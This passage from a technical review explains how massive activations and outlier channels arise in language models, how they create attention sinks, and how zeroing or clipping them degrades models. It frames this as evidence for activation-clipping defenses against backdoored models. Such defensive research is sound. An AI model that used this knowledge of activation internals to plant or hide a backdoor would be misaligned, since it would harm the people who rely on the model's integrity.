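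This formula explains most of the pattern. Only a few channels spike because only a few have a large gain. The spike channels of a model share nearly the same direction s, so a token that aligns with s makes them all spike together, and the ratio between the channels depends only on their gains. The LLaMA2-7B figures fit this well. The two largest magnitudes, 2,622 and 1,547, have a ratio of 1.69. The next two, 802 and 477, have a ratio of 1.68, which suggests that they come from the same two channels at the second spike token.

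Oh and colleagues had already traced massive activations to the products of the gate and up projections in one early feed-forward block. They defined "massive weights" as the rows of the gate and up matrices that produce the largest products. In Llama-3-8B, the rows for the top five products make up about 0.0005% of the model's parameters. The block is in layer 2 of 32 in that model, layer 4 of 80 in Llama-3-70B and layer 6 of 126 in Llama-3.1-405B.

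### Why the first token spikes

The amplifier works only on tokens whose vectors point in a particular direction, and almost any token's vector does when the token comes first. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tried every item in the vocabularies of seven models in the first position. Depending on the model, between 98.40% and 99.93% of the items became spike tokens there, but they rarely did in later positions. In LLaMA2-7B, the 113 of 32,000 items that didn't spike were mainly rare characters whose embeddings had apparently changed little during training.

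The reason is that the first token can attend only to itself. Softmax gives it a weight of exactly one in every head, so the attention block applies the same linear map to it in every prompt:

F(x) = Σ_heads W_Oᵀ W_Vᵀ x

where W_V is a head's value matrix and W_O is its output matrix. Training can shape this fixed map so that it turns nearly any embedding toward s.

Periods and newlines reach a similar state through a different mechanism. Their embeddings align closely with the learned scale of RMSNorm, which makes them unusually large after normalization. In many early-layer heads, these tokens then attend mostly to themselves, so they undergo nearly the same transformation as a first token.

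Sun, Chen and colleagues suggest why training might favor these tokens. Every later token can attend to the first one, and a period carries little meaning that a spike could overwrite. Spikes also appear only after one or more layers, so attention can copy a token's meaning elsewhere before a spike overwrites it.

### A single gating channel

The derivation's weak point is its assumption about SiLU. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption by comparing the gate vector before and after SiLU, at the first token of random inputs. If SiLU changed nothing, the cosine similarity and the ratio of lengths would both be 1.

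| Model | Cosine similarity | Length ratio | Gating channel | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.81 | 310 | + |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.92 | 0.77 | 717 | + |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.86 | 0.62 | 894 | + |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2 | − |
| QwQ-32B | 0.30 | 0.12 | 4626 | − |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.23 | 0.16 | 1395 | − |

Mao and colleagues conclude that only one of the six models, LLaMA-2-7B, approximately meets the assumption. A looser threshold could also include DeepSeek-R1-8B, which comes almost as close. But the assumption clearly fails in the last two models, where SiLU removes more than 80% of the vector's length.

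The researchers' own explanation starts with the input to the feed-forward block that produces the spikes, which is in the second layer of LLaMA-3.2-1B. For one random sequence that began with the Czech word *stejně*, the first token's normalized input to that block was 8.807 in channel 894 and less than 2 in magnitude in every other channel. The other four tokens had values between −0.763 and 1.029 in channel 894, which the researchers call the massive activation gating channel.

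Researchers tested whether channel 894 causes the massive activations by feeding the block random numbers instead of text. Swapping the largest number into channel 894 produced massive activations in the output, but swapping it into channel 0 or 1742 did not. Drawing the numbers from a distribution with more extreme values raised the largest output from about 40 to about 400.

The mathematics is similar to the earlier derivation but treats SiLU more carefully. Suppose that channel c of the input has a large positive value v and the other channels stay fixed. Then g_i · x is roughly v times the gate weight G_ic. If that weight is positive, SiLU leaves the result almost unchanged, and if it is negative, SiLU reduces it to nearly zero. The up matrix contributes another factor of v, so for large v

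y ≈ v² · Σ_i G_ic U_ic D_i, summed over the i with G_ic > 0

where U_ic is the up weight and D_i is the i-th column of the down matrix. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, one column accounts for 99.98% of the squared weight in this sum, and that column already has the shape of a massive activation, with a few huge entries. The other five models combine two or three similar columns. Where the table shows a minus sign, the spikes appear when the gating channel is strongly negative.

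In both accounts, the spikes arise in an early feed-forward block and grow with the square of the input. The accounts would coincide if the direction s lay almost entirely along one channel. The gating-channel account has the advantage that it works for the Qwen models, where SiLU switches off much of the gate. It is still an approximation for very large v, and Mao and colleagues acknowledge that some models may need several gating channels. It also does not explain why training selects a particular channel.

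Shi and colleagues found that the learned scale in the RMSNorm before the feed-forward block also contributes to the spikes. In layer 7 of Qwen3-4B, it enlarges the first token much more than the others. When they removed that RMSNorm, the spikes remained but were much smaller. When they removed the feed-forward block instead, the first token still grew in the middle layers, but its large values faded with depth. So other parts of the network can start a spike but can't maintain it. The scale's role is compatible with both derivations, because Sun, Canziani and colleagues fold the scale into the weight matrices, and Mao and colleagues measure the input after applying it.

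### From spikes to attention sinks

The next block receives only a normalized copy of a spike token's enormous hidden state. In LLaMA2-7B, the first token's hidden state has values of about 2,557 and −1,507 in its two spike channels and a few tenths in most others. This vector's length is about 2,968, and RMSNorm rescales it to 64 (leaving out the learned scale). The two large entries become 55.1 and −32.5, and an entry of 0.2 becomes 0.004, so the normalized copy contains almost nothing specific to the token.

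If the second spike token has values of 802 and −477, normalization likewise turns them into 55.0 and −32.7. This spike is less than a third as large as the first, but it gives the next block nearly the same input because the ratio between the channels is the same. Sun, Canziani and colleagues confirmed that spike tokens point in different directions before the step-up block but have cosine similarities close to 1 after it.

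Clipping could interfere by changing the ratio between the two values. A bound of 100 on every channel would cut both to a magnitude of 100, and the normalized entries would become roughly 45 and −45. The vector would still be sparse but would point in a different direction.

Each attention head computes a token's key by multiplying its normalized hidden state by the key matrix. For a spike token with only two entries that matter, the key is approximately

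k ≈ 55 · (row 1415 of the key matrix) − 32 · (row 2533)

This vector is the same in every prompt. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) likewise describes the projection of normalized spike tokens into keys as selecting a few fixed columns.

A head can then learn to use the fixed key as a default target. In some heads, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens, so the spike token becomes an attention sink, meaning it gets much of the attention whatever the text means. In other heads, the queries lie closer to ordinary keys, and attention depends on content.

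In LLaMA2-7B, attention scores between ordinary tokens tend to be negative from layer 3 onward, while scores for spike tokens are slightly positive. Softmax magnifies this gap. For example, if one spike token scored 1 and 99 other tokens scored −5 each, the spike token would get about 80% of the attention.

Mao and colleagues tested the connection in LLaMA-3.2-1B by changing only the first token's gating channel. Normally the first token received 89% of the attention in the next layer, averaged over ten sentences. Setting the channel to −7.5 or below cut this to about 46%, and the massive activations disappeared at the strongly negative value they checked. But any setting above −2.5, including zero, left the share near 89%, so the sink doesn't require channel 894's high value of 8.8. Perhaps the first token's other channels also help to produce the spike, or a much smaller spike is enough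 because normalization removes most of the difference.

### Why a spike acts as a bias

A bias is a constant that a layer adds regardless of its input, like b in y = Wx + b. The attention blocks of LLaMA2-7B have no such constant, but spike tokens can supply one. Like its key, a spike token's value vector is fixed, so when a head puts most of its attention on that token, the head's output is mostly a fixed vector. Attending to the spike token also lets the head ignore the rest of the text when none of it is relevant, even though its attention weights must add up to one.

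Sun, Chen and colleagues checked this by splitting the attention output into the contribution from spike tokens and the contribution from all other tokens. In LLaMA2-7B, the spike tokens' contribution was nearly identical at every later token of a sentence and very similar across sentences. Replacing the massive activations with their averages left the model's perplexity essentially unchanged, as one would expect of a constant, while setting them to zero ruined the model.

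The constant vector that a spike produces after normalization matters more than the spike's size, because once a spike dominates the normalized vector, making it larger changes little. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a series of 7-billion-parameter models and counted an attention head as having a sink if one early token received more than 30% of its attention on average. With standard settings, the largest activation was 3,818 and 46.0% of heads had a sink. Without weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, the largest activation rose to 12,275 but the share of heads with a sink fell to 33.8%. With twice as much training data, the largest activation fell to 1,848 and the share rose to 63.3%.

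Models can also learn attention sinks without massive activations. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) recounts one explanation of why the two usually occur together, which is that a token that many later tokens attend to also collects their gradients, the signals that adjust the weights during training. Weakening those gradients on the path through the value vectors suppressed the massive activations but not the sinks. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes three more cases in which a design change shrank the largest activations while the first token kept much of its attention. These changes act during training, so a defender who clips a finished model still has to deal with the sinks it has already learned to form through massive activations.

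## Outlier features and why quantization must handle them

Massive activations occur at only a few tokens, but many large language models also have outlier features, which are channels with unusually large values at most tokens. These values are usually in the tens, far below the thousands that massive activations can reach, but a model can produce more than 100,000 of them on one text. Outlier features drew attention because they spoiled early attempts to run large models with 8-bit numbers.

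### The definition

*LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) defines an outlier feature as a channel with values that have a magnitude of at least 6 and occur in at least 25% of the model's layers and at 6% or more of the token positions.

The thresholds come from quantization experiments. The researchers found that 8-bit models stopped losing accuracy once they used higher precision for every channel with a value of 6 or more. They then chose the two percentages so that their smallest model would have only one outlier feature. The 6 is an absolute value, not a number of standard deviations, although Chen and colleagues describe this as a six-sigma rule.

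Dettmers and colleagues looked for outlier features in the inputs to a model's weight matrices. Most of these inputs are normalized copies of the hidden state. Sun, Chen and colleagues instead measured massive activations in the residual stream, before normalization.

### Growth with model size

The table covers five models that Meta trained with the same software. "Typical size" is the median magnitude in the most common outlier channel, and "plain 8-bit" uses one scale for a whole matrix of activations. The last column gives the perplexity with Dettmers and colleagues' 8-bit method.

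| Parameters | Outlier features | Layers | Token positions | Typical size | Full-precision perplexity | Plain 8-bit | LLM.int8() |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 2 | 25% | 22% | 23 | 25.65 | 87.76 | 25.83 |
| 1.3B | 4 | 64% | 47% | 21 | 15.91 | 16.55 | 15.93 |
| 2.7B | 5 | 52% | 18% | 16 | 14.43 | 15.11 | 14.44 |
| 6.7B | 6 | 100% | 75% | 40 | 13.30 | 14.59 | 13.24 |
| 13B | 7 | 100% | 73% | 58 | 12.45 | 19.08 | 12.45 |

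At 6.7 billion parameters, outlier features appear in every layer and at about three quarters of token positions. A 2,048-token text produces about 150,000 outlier values, concentrated in the same six channels. At 13 billion parameters, plain 8-bit numbers raise the model's perplexity above that of the 8-bit model with a tenth as many parameters. The smallest model is an exception to this pattern, because plain 8-bit numbers raise its perplexity most even though outliers appear in only a quarter of its layers.

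The researchers describe a sudden shift in outlier features between 6 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, but the two models come from different developers. The smaller is EleutherAI's GPT-J and the larger is Meta's. When the researchers plotted outlier features against perplexity instead of size, the number grew smoothly as models got better at predicting text.

Model size alone doesn't produce outlier features. *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale* (2023) applied the same three thresholds to its own models and found no outlier features in any of the 6-billion-parameter variants or the fully trained models. A fixed threshold of 6 could miss outliers in a model whose activations are small overall, but most of the variants still had none at 4.2.

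### How a value of 60 erases a value of 0.2

In the 13-billion-parameter model, outlier values are near 60, while the other channels usually stay between −3.5 and 3.5. With the usual 8-bit scale, each step is 60/127, or about 0.47. A value of 0.2 is less than half a step from zero, so it rounds to zero, while 0.3 rounds to 0.47. The ordinary channels can use only 15 of the 255 levels. Without the outlier, the step would be about 0.028, and 0.2 would round to 0.19.

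One remedy is to give each token its own scale. This works fairly well for massive activations, which then reduce precision only for their own token. It helps little with an outlier feature, because nearly every token has a large value in that channel. In the 13-billion-parameter model, per-token scales lowered the 8-bit perplexity only from 19.08 to 16.49.

A separate scale for each channel would isolate the outlier feature, but it would remove the speed advantage of 8-bit matrix multiplication. Each output is a sum of products across channels, so the hardware would have to undo a different scale for each product before adding them.

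Engineers can also take advantage of most outlier features having values of only one sign. If the values run from −60 to 3.5, a scheme that covers just this range has a step of 0.25, and 0.2 becomes 0.25 instead of zero. With one scale per matrix, this change lowered the 13-billion-parameter model's perplexity from 19.08 to 13.94, which is still worse than full precision.

Chen and colleagues tested clipping the range in eight recent models, at the layer where each has its largest values. When the largest value set the range, the rounding error in most models with medium or large peaks had 4% to 10% of the signal's energy. When they clipped at the 99.9th percentile instead, the error had nearly as much energy as the signal. This measure exaggerates the importance of massive activations, because a single value in the thousands can hold more energy than all the ordinary values at its token.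 It shows that clipping removed those values, but it doesn't measure how well the clipped model would predict text.

### Keeping outlier channels at 16 bits

Dettmers and colleagues avoided clipping with a method called mixed-precision decomposition, which multiplies a matrix of activations X by a weight matrix W as follows.

1. Find every channel in which X has a value above 6 in magnitude.
2. Multiply these channels by the matching rows of W at 16 bits.
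3. Multiply all the other channels at 8 bits, with a scale for each token and each column of W.
4. Add the two results.

If O is the set of outlier channels, the calculation is

XW ≈ Σ_{c in O} X_c W_c + S · Σ_{c not in O} X_c W_c

where X_c is the column of X for channel c and W_c is the matching row of W. The second sum uses 8-bit whole numbers, and S converts its result back to the original scale. No value in the 8-bit part exceeds 6, so the step is at most about 0.047 and 0.2 becomes 0.19 or better.

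Models of up to 13 billion parameters have at most seven outlier features, so the 16-bit part adds only about 0.1% to memory use. The method matches full precision almost exactly (last column of the table). It also nearly halved the memory needed for the open model BLOOM-176B.

The method works because it keeps the value of 60 at full size. Quantization has to accommodate outliers because 8-bit numbers can't represent 60 and 0.2 accurately on one scale. This rounding problem disappears at 16 bits, so a defender who clips activations at full precision doesn't have to solve it. But the model depends on outliers at any precision, since setting the outlier channels to zero raised perplexity by 600% to 1,000%.

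### Channel 308 in BERT

Outlier channels were already known in smaller models. *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva et al., 2021) found them by inspecting weights instead of activations. Each layer of BERT ends with layer normalization, which multiplies every channel by a learned scale γ and adds a learned bias β. The researchers looked for channels where both γ and β were at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half of the layers.

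BERT-base has two outlier channels out of 768, numbers 308 and 381. In a sample of Wikipedia text, up to 95% of tokens had abnormally large values in these channels. Kovaleva and colleagues found the same pattern in five other BERT-family models and a similar one in GPT-2. Two published copies of BERT-base have their outliers in different channels, so the positions seem to arise by chance during training.

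*Outlier Suppression* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) traced the large values in channel 308 mainly to the normalization's learned scale, γ. The normalization's output reached about −60, while the biases were only between about 0 and 3. Channel 308 stood out in both γ and the output, and leaving out γ made the output much less extreme.

They could leave it out without changing the model because the next weight matrix can absorb the scale:

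W(γ ⊙ x) = (W ⊙ γ)x

Here ⊙ means multiplying each channel of x, or each column of W, by that channel's entry in γ. After one LayerNorm in the middle of the network, moving γ into W raised the cosine similarity between the original activations and their 6-bit versions from 93.3% to 99.0%. The residual path still needs the multiplication by γ, so the large value returns there.

This result makes a natural clipping bound harder to define. The same bound on the input to the next matrix could clip channel 308 in the original BERT but nothing in the rewritten one, even though both models compute the same function.

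Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025), in *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*, found a similar effect of the learned scale in newer decoders. In LLaMA-13B, outlier channels first appeared in large numbers at the first normalization, where they came from multiplying by γ rather than from dividing by the standard deviation. Some channels became outliers later, when the query and key matrices processed the normalized input. *OScaR* (2026), a paper on compressing stored keys and values, likewise reports that outlier channels are prominent in queries and keys but much weaker in values.

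### Large channels with small weights

*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, a January 2026 paper from Alibaba's Qwen team and others, describes nearly the opposite arrangement in recent decoders. A few channels, which the researchers call residual sinks, have large values at most tokens in the residual stream, but the learned scale applied after normalization is tiny there. In one test model, the scale was close to 1 in most channels and fell as low as 0.004 in the outlier channel.

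One proposal is that residual sinks serve to shrink the other channels. Suppose 4,095 channels have a magnitude of 1 and one outlier channel has a value of 64. The outlier raises the root mean square from 1 to about 1.41, so RMSNorm reduces the ordinary channels to about 0.71. It reduces the outlier to about 45, which a learned scale of 0.006 then cuts to 0.27. The outlier therefore affects the next block mainly by shrinking the other channels. Clipping it from 64 to 10 would make those channels about 40% larger.

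Channel 308 in BERT is enlarged by a large normalization scale γ, whereas a small γ in a modern decoder shrinks a residual sink before it enters the next block. The effects differ partly because BERT passes on its normalized output as the hidden state, while a modern decoder normalizes only the copy that enters each block. A residual sink could therefore look extreme in the residual stream but ordinary at the inputs where Dettmers and colleagues searched, so the number of outlier features researchers find depends on where they measure.

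### Word frequency and the optimizer

Neither account of γ explains why training singles out a few channels. *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) found that in BERT and RoBERTa, the size of a token's value in an outlier channel correlates with how often the token occurs in the pretraining data. The correlation is strongest in the early layers for channel 308 and in the middle layers for channel 381. Without these channels, BERT predicted common tokens too often and rare ones too seldom.

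The same channels help attention heads focus on punctuation and special tokens, much as massive activations support attention sinks in decoders. Puccetti and colleagues found no outliers in a protein model and an audio model, whose vocabularies have only 30 to 40 items, which is consistent with uneven word frequencies causing outliers. But they found two outlier channels in a Vision Transformer, which reads image patches and has no vocabulary, so word frequency can't be the whole cause.

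Another explanation is that the outliers come from Adam, the standard optimizer for language models, which adapts the step size for each weight separately. *S2D* (2026) summarizes evidence that models trained with Adam develop far more extreme channels than models trained with plain stochastic gradient descent. In one of the cited experiments, changing the coordinate system removed the outliers without lowering performance. *S2D* concludes that the extreme sizes are mostly artifacts of optimization, while the Qwen team holds that they are useful. Both can be right, because a model may rely on channels that another optimizer would not have enlarged.

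### Telling outlier features from massive activations

A massive activation is a single number, while an outlier feature is all the values of one channel across tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues checked whether the two overlap by applying the thresholds from *LLM.int8()* to 100 long texts and keeping the channels that qualified in more than 90 of them. They found 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none in a channel with massive activations.

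On short texts, this test could misclassify a spike token's channels as outlier features. In a ten-token sentence, a single spike token makes up 10% of the positions, which is above the 6% threshold. In a text of 4,096 tokens, two spike tokens make up only about 0.05%.

The separation in LLaMA2 isn't universal either. In Qwen3-235B, the first token has values above 1,000 in channels 1806 and 1423, and channel 1423 is also large at most other tokens. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports a similar mixture in GPT2-Medium, where the same channels are large at every position but most extreme at the first. It nevertheless concludes that the outlier channels and the strong attention to the first token are unrelated and require separate solutions.

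Qwen3-Next is evidence that outlier features can exist without massive activations. The largest value in its residual stream is only 38.5, too small for a massive activation, yet channel 1572 is consistently larger than the others. The Qwen team makes the same claim about OpenAI's GPT-OSS, but Chen and colleagues found conflicting evidence. In GPT-OSS-20B, they measured a value of 43,008 at a token whose median magnitude was about 6, which is clearly a massive activation.

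The terminology makes such results harder to compare. Raman and colleagues separate massive activations from "channel-wise outliers", and they count a channel as an outlier only if its values have a standard deviation below one third. The most common outlier feature in Dettmers and colleagues' largest model would apparently fail this test, since the middle half of its values runs from −63 to −45.

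*Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) sorts outliers by whether they occur in activations, weights or attention scores. Its "activation outliers" are massive activations, because they must exceed 1,000 times the average magnitude and, in LLaMA2-7B, lie in channels 1415 and 2533. *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (2026), a paper on image generators, uses "massive activations" for fixed channels that are large across many tokens, which in a language model would be outlier features.

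## What a model loses when its natural outliers are clipped

Researchers test how much a trained model depends on its outliers by changing those values and measuring the damage. They do this in one of three ways:

- **Zeroing** replaces the value with 0.
- **Fixing** replaces it with a constant, usually its average over other texts.
- **Clipping** cuts it back to the nearest bound.

Zeroing turns an activation spike of 2,557 into 0, fixing leaves it near 2,557, and clipping to between −50 and 50 reduces it to 50. The backdoor defenses discussed here clip activations, but most published experiments on large decoders zero or fix them, so their results are only indirect evidence about the effect of a clipping bound.

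### Four numbers in LLaMA2-7B

Sun, Chen and colleagues changed the massive activations only in the layer where they first appear (layer 2 in LLaMA2-7B and layer 4 in LLaMA2-13B) and let the rest of the network run as usual. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles (WikiText), web pages (C4) and books (PG-19), and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning benchmarks without worked examples.

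| Model | Massive activations | WikiText | C4 | PG-19 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | Unchanged | 5.47 | 7.85 | 8.57 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Zeroed | infinite | infinite | infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Fixed at their means | 5.47 | 7.86 | 8.59 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Unchanged | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Zeroed | 5,729 | 5,526 | 4,759 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Fixed at their means | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.92% |

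Three of the benchmarks offer two answers and the other two usually offer four, so guessing would average about 40%. Zeroing at most four activations therefore left LLaMA2-7B no better than chance. In a control test, zeroing the same number of activations of about median size did not lower performance.

The infinite perplexity probably reflects numerical overflow. When Owen and colleagues repeated the test on LLaMA2-7B with a BOS token at the start of each text, they got a perplexity of about 9,000 on WikiText. A model that gave equal probability to all 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary would score 32,000, so a model that scores 9,000 is still useless.

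Fixing the spikes at their average values did no harm, even though the averages came from a different set of texts. This fits the spikes' role as a constant bias. The usual spike may not be ideal, since Shi and colleagues report that making the spike token's representation less rigid consistently improved performance.

### Models that tolerate zeroing

Owen and colleagues ran the same test on 17 models with massive activations, and the results varied widely. The table shows perplexity on WikiText before and after zeroing these activations.

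| Effect of zeroing | Models |
|---|---|
| Perplexity in the thousands or higher | LLaMA-2-7B (5.13 → 8,977), LLaMA-3.2-1B (9.07 → 6,249), LLaMA-3.2-3B (7.26 → 18,441), OLMo-7B (7.14 → 15,550), Mistral-7B (4.99 → 26 million), Gemma-7B (6.40 → about 3 × 10²⁴) |
| Perplexity 10 to 25 times higher | Falcon-7B (10.89 → 109.65), Gemma-2-2B (8.05 → 101.73), Gemma-3-4B (6.88 → 172.25) |
| Perplexity at most 11% higher | GPT-2, Phi-2, OPT-6.7B, Falcon-2-11B (4.91 → 5.28), Gemma-2-9B (6.38 → 7.09), Gemma-3-1B (9.79 → 10.21), Gemma-3-12B (5.49 → 5.52), Phi-4 (6.08 → 6.23) |

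In the last group, perplexity sometimes rose more on books, by 20% for Falcon-2-11B and 27% for Gemma-3-1B. Fixing the values at their means hardly changed perplexity in any group.

The size of a massive activation is a poor guide to its importance. Gemma-3-12B has activations too large for the float16 format, yet removing them did almost no harm. Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would collapse. They saw only a weak tendency for the damage to be worst in models whose massive activations rise sharply in the first layers, stay level, and fall sharply at the end. Gemma-7B collapsed without following that pattern.

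Some models' tolerance may also come from the test zeroing the values only where they first appear, since later layers in some models can build them up again. In Phi-2, massive activations grow over many layers, and in Falcon-2-11B they rise in several steps in the middle of the network. A defense that clips after every layer would cut each new increase, so it could harm these models more than a single round of zeroing does.

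### Removing the weights behind the spikes

Oh and colleagues zeroed the weights that produce the spikes, which are the top five rows of massive weights in one early feed-forward block. In a second test, they kept those five rows and zeroed all the others in the gate and up matrices. The table shows average accuracy on the same five benchmarks.

| Model | Original | Five rows zeroed | Only those five kept |
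|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 73.0% | 39.4% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 80.1% | 38.9% | 59.4% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 81.3% | 38.1% | 76.4% |

Zeroing the five rows left even the 405-billion-parameter Llama model performing at chance and raised its average perplexity from 3.61 to 1,135. Meta's instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B only repeated the user's prompt.

Other model families were more robust. Mixtral declined considerably only when the attack reached 50 rows, and it never broke down completely. Among the Phi-3 models, robustness varied with size. Oh and colleagues suggest that longer training with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, made the 14-billion-parameter version less dependent on a few weights. Gemma-2 lost almost no accuracy even when the team removed both matrices from the block.

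Gemma-2's result seems to conflict with Owen and colleagues' finding that zeroing activations made Gemma-2-2B's perplexity 12 times higher, but both could be right. Other blocks can still produce large values after one block's weights are removed, whereas zeroing removes the values whatever their source. The two teams also used different measures, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions can stay high even when perplexity rises.

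Fine-tuning can reduce a model's dependence on its massive weights. Oh and colleagues randomly zeroed these weights during fine-tuning, with a probability that started at 80% and fell to zero. When they used a fine-tuning method called DoRA, zeroing the top three rows afterward lowered Llama-3-8B's score only from 76.4% to 72.7%, compared with 40.3% after ordinary DoRA fine-tuning. With the more common method LoRA, the training raised the score after zeroing only from 40.4% to 47.7%. A defender might use such training to prepare a model for clipping, although Oh and colleagues tested only zeroing.

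### Zeroing outlier features

Dettmers and colleagues tested outlier features, which are large at most tokens, by zeroing their whole channels before the attention blocks computed queries, keys and values. The average share of attention on the most-attended token fell from about 40% to about 20%. To measure this effect in each layer separately, they passed the original attention weights on to later layers. When they let the damage accumulate through the network, perplexity rose by the 600% to 1,000% mentioned earlier. Zeroing seven random channels raised it by only 0.1%.

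Kovaleva and colleagues had found similar damage in BERT-family models, which learn by filling in masked words. They set the normalization scale and bias of the outlier channels to zero in every layer. In BERT-base, changing these 48 parameters raised the loss on masked words from 2.30 to 4.53, or perplexity from about 10 to about 93. RoBERTa's loss rose from 1.99 to 7.85, and in a passage about *Ghostbusters* it filled the gap in "comedy, ___, and horror" with "dinner". Removing random channels had almost no effect on either model.

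Disabling BERT's outlier channels did much more damage after fine-tuning than before it. When Kovaleva and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for a task and then disabled both outlier channels, accuracy on movie-review sentiment (SST-2) fell 20.8 points from 92.5%. When they disabled the channels before fine-tuning, accuracy fell only 1.7 points, and no task in the comparison lost more than 2.9 points. So BERT could learn the tasks without these channels, even though a classifier fine-tuned with them depended on them.

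Clipping can do less damage than zeroing because a clipped channel keeps the values within its bounds. When BadActs clipped every neuron in the same BERT model on SST-2, clean accuracy fell much less than it did after zeroing just two channels. The comparison favors clipping, though, because BadActs chose its intervals to preserve the model's outputs.

### Outliers that RoBERTa can spare

Wei and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a model can do without some outliers. They clipped activations inside RoBERTa's feed-forward blocks, right after the nonlinear function GELU, without rounding anything to fewer bits. They tested the model on QNLI, a task in which it decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Cutting all values between 10 and 100 down to 10 left accuracy unchanged at 91.02%. A tighter bound, which cut too many of the remaining outliers, lowered accuracy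 abruptly to 85.93%.

The harmless outliers covered most of the numerical range but belonged to only about 3% of tokens. Wei and colleagues used this fact to search for a bound quickly. They take the largest activation of each token and set the bound at a chosen quantile of those maxima:

c = quantile({max(x₁), max(x₂), …, max(x_T)}, α)

Here x_t is the vector of activations at token t, T is the number of tokens, and α is the quantile. If 3% of tokens have a maximum above 10, setting α to 0.97 puts the bound near 10. The method tries several values of α and keeps the one that changes the quantized model's final output least.

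The location of the clipping helps explain why RoBERTa tolerated it so well. A value after GELU affects its block's output through only one column of the next weight matrix, so clipping the value from a to c changes the output by (a − c) times that column. In a modern decoder's residual stream, by contrast, a large value affects every channel through normalization and persists through many layers.

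However, clipping inside the feed-forward block isn't always safe. In Llama-3-8B, massive activations start at the corresponding point in layer 2, and Oh and colleagues destroyed the model by removing the weights that produce them. Clipping tightly there might do similar harm. RoBERTa only had to choose between two labels in this test, so the result doesn't show whether a model could still write coherent text after such clipping.

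### A spike token under a bound of 50

Normalization spreads the effect of clipping, as in the earlier five-channel example, and the effect is larger in a hidden state of realistic size. As an illustration, suppose there are 4,096 channels. Two have spikes of 2,557 and −1,507, which match the averages in LLaMA2-7B, and the rest have ordinary values of 0.3. The defender clips the residual stream at −50 and 50, and RMSNorm (without its learned scale) rescales the result to a length of 64.

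| Hidden state | Spike channels | Each ordinary channel |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,557 and −1,507 | 0.3 |
| Original, normalized | 55.1 and −32.5 | 0.006 |
| Clipped | 50 and −50 | 0.3 |
| Clipped, normalized | 43.7 and −43.7 | 0.26 |

Clipping reduces the vector's length from 2,968 to 73, so normalization multiplies the ordinary channels by 0.87 instead of 0.02. This makes the ordinary values, which carry the token's own content, 40 times as large in the next block's input. Clipping also removes the fixed ratio of about 1.7 to 1 between the spikes and turns the whole vector by about 21 degrees.

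Attention heads that use the spike token as a sink rely on its key being nearly constant. After clipping, the key would mix the two spike channels in the wrong proportions and vary more with the token's content. Some sinks might survive, because Mao and colleagues found strong attention to the first token over a wide range of settings for its gating channel. If the learned scale were very small in the spike channels, the growth of the ordinary values would matter more than the lost ratio between those channels.

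Separate bounds for each channel could preserve the ratio between the two spikes. Suppose channel 1415 is near zero except for a spike of 2,557 at one token in 4,096. Its standard deviation is then about 40, and a bound at four standard deviations cuts the spike to about 160. The same rule cuts the other channel's spike from −1,507 to about −94. After normalization, the spikes are 55 and −32, almost exactly their original normalized values. The ordinary channels are at 0.10, which is still 16 times too large, but the vector points in nearly its original direction.

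Clipping may also create new spikes in late blocks. In LLaMA2-7B, block 62, which Sun, Canziani and colleagues identified as the step-down block, normally cancels the spikes. If it still added −2,557 and 1,507 to a token whose spikes had been clipped to 50 and −50, the result would be −2,507 and 1,457, a new pair of spikes with the signs reversed.

The block would probably add somewhat less, because its output depends on its input. If it amplifies inputs in proportion to the squared cosine of their angle to a preferred direction, as in the formula for spike-producing blocks, and the normal spike vector points exactly in that direction, then turning the vector by 21 degrees would leave 88% of the usual output. The clipped token would end up with values of about −2,190 and 1,270.

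The final attention block would then compute a key with nearly the opposite sign. In the earlier example, the sink's score would fall from 1 to about −1, and its share of the attention would fall from 80% to about 36%. Clipping again after block 62 would reduce the new spikes to −50 and 50, but their signs would still be wrong. In Llama-3-8B, the canceling block is the last one, so reversed spikes would distort only the prediction at the spike token itself.

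This effect is an inference from how the blocks work, and none of the intervention studies discussed here reports what late blocks add after clipping. It is one reason zeroing may be an unreliable substitute for clipping, because a zeroed token has no spike to trigger the late block, so the block may add very little.

### Clipping decoders directly

Few studies have directly tested clipping in trained decoders. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* reports that clipping massive activations after training often makes a model's output nearly random. However, the two studies it cites as evidence of this harm, by Kovaleva and colleagues and by Sun, Chen and colleagues, zeroed the outliers rather than clipping them.

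In the paper's own experiments, the Qwen team and its collaborators clipped every value in the residual stream while training 2-billion-parameter decoders on 120 billion tokens. Without a limit, the largest activation reached about 6,000 and the final loss was 1.964. With a limit of 10 or 100, training broke down early. With a limit of 1,000, training finished, but the loss spiked often and ended at 1.970, a perplexity about 0.6% higher than without a limit.

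The limits harmed models with gated attention much less. In these models, a learned gate can scale down a head's output without an attention sink. Even with a limit of 10, such a model finished training with a loss of 1.960, compared with 1.957 without a limit. These results suggest that attention's dependence on massive activations causes most of the instability. A finished model without such gates can't adjust its weights to a new limit, so a limit of 100 would probably seriously harm it.

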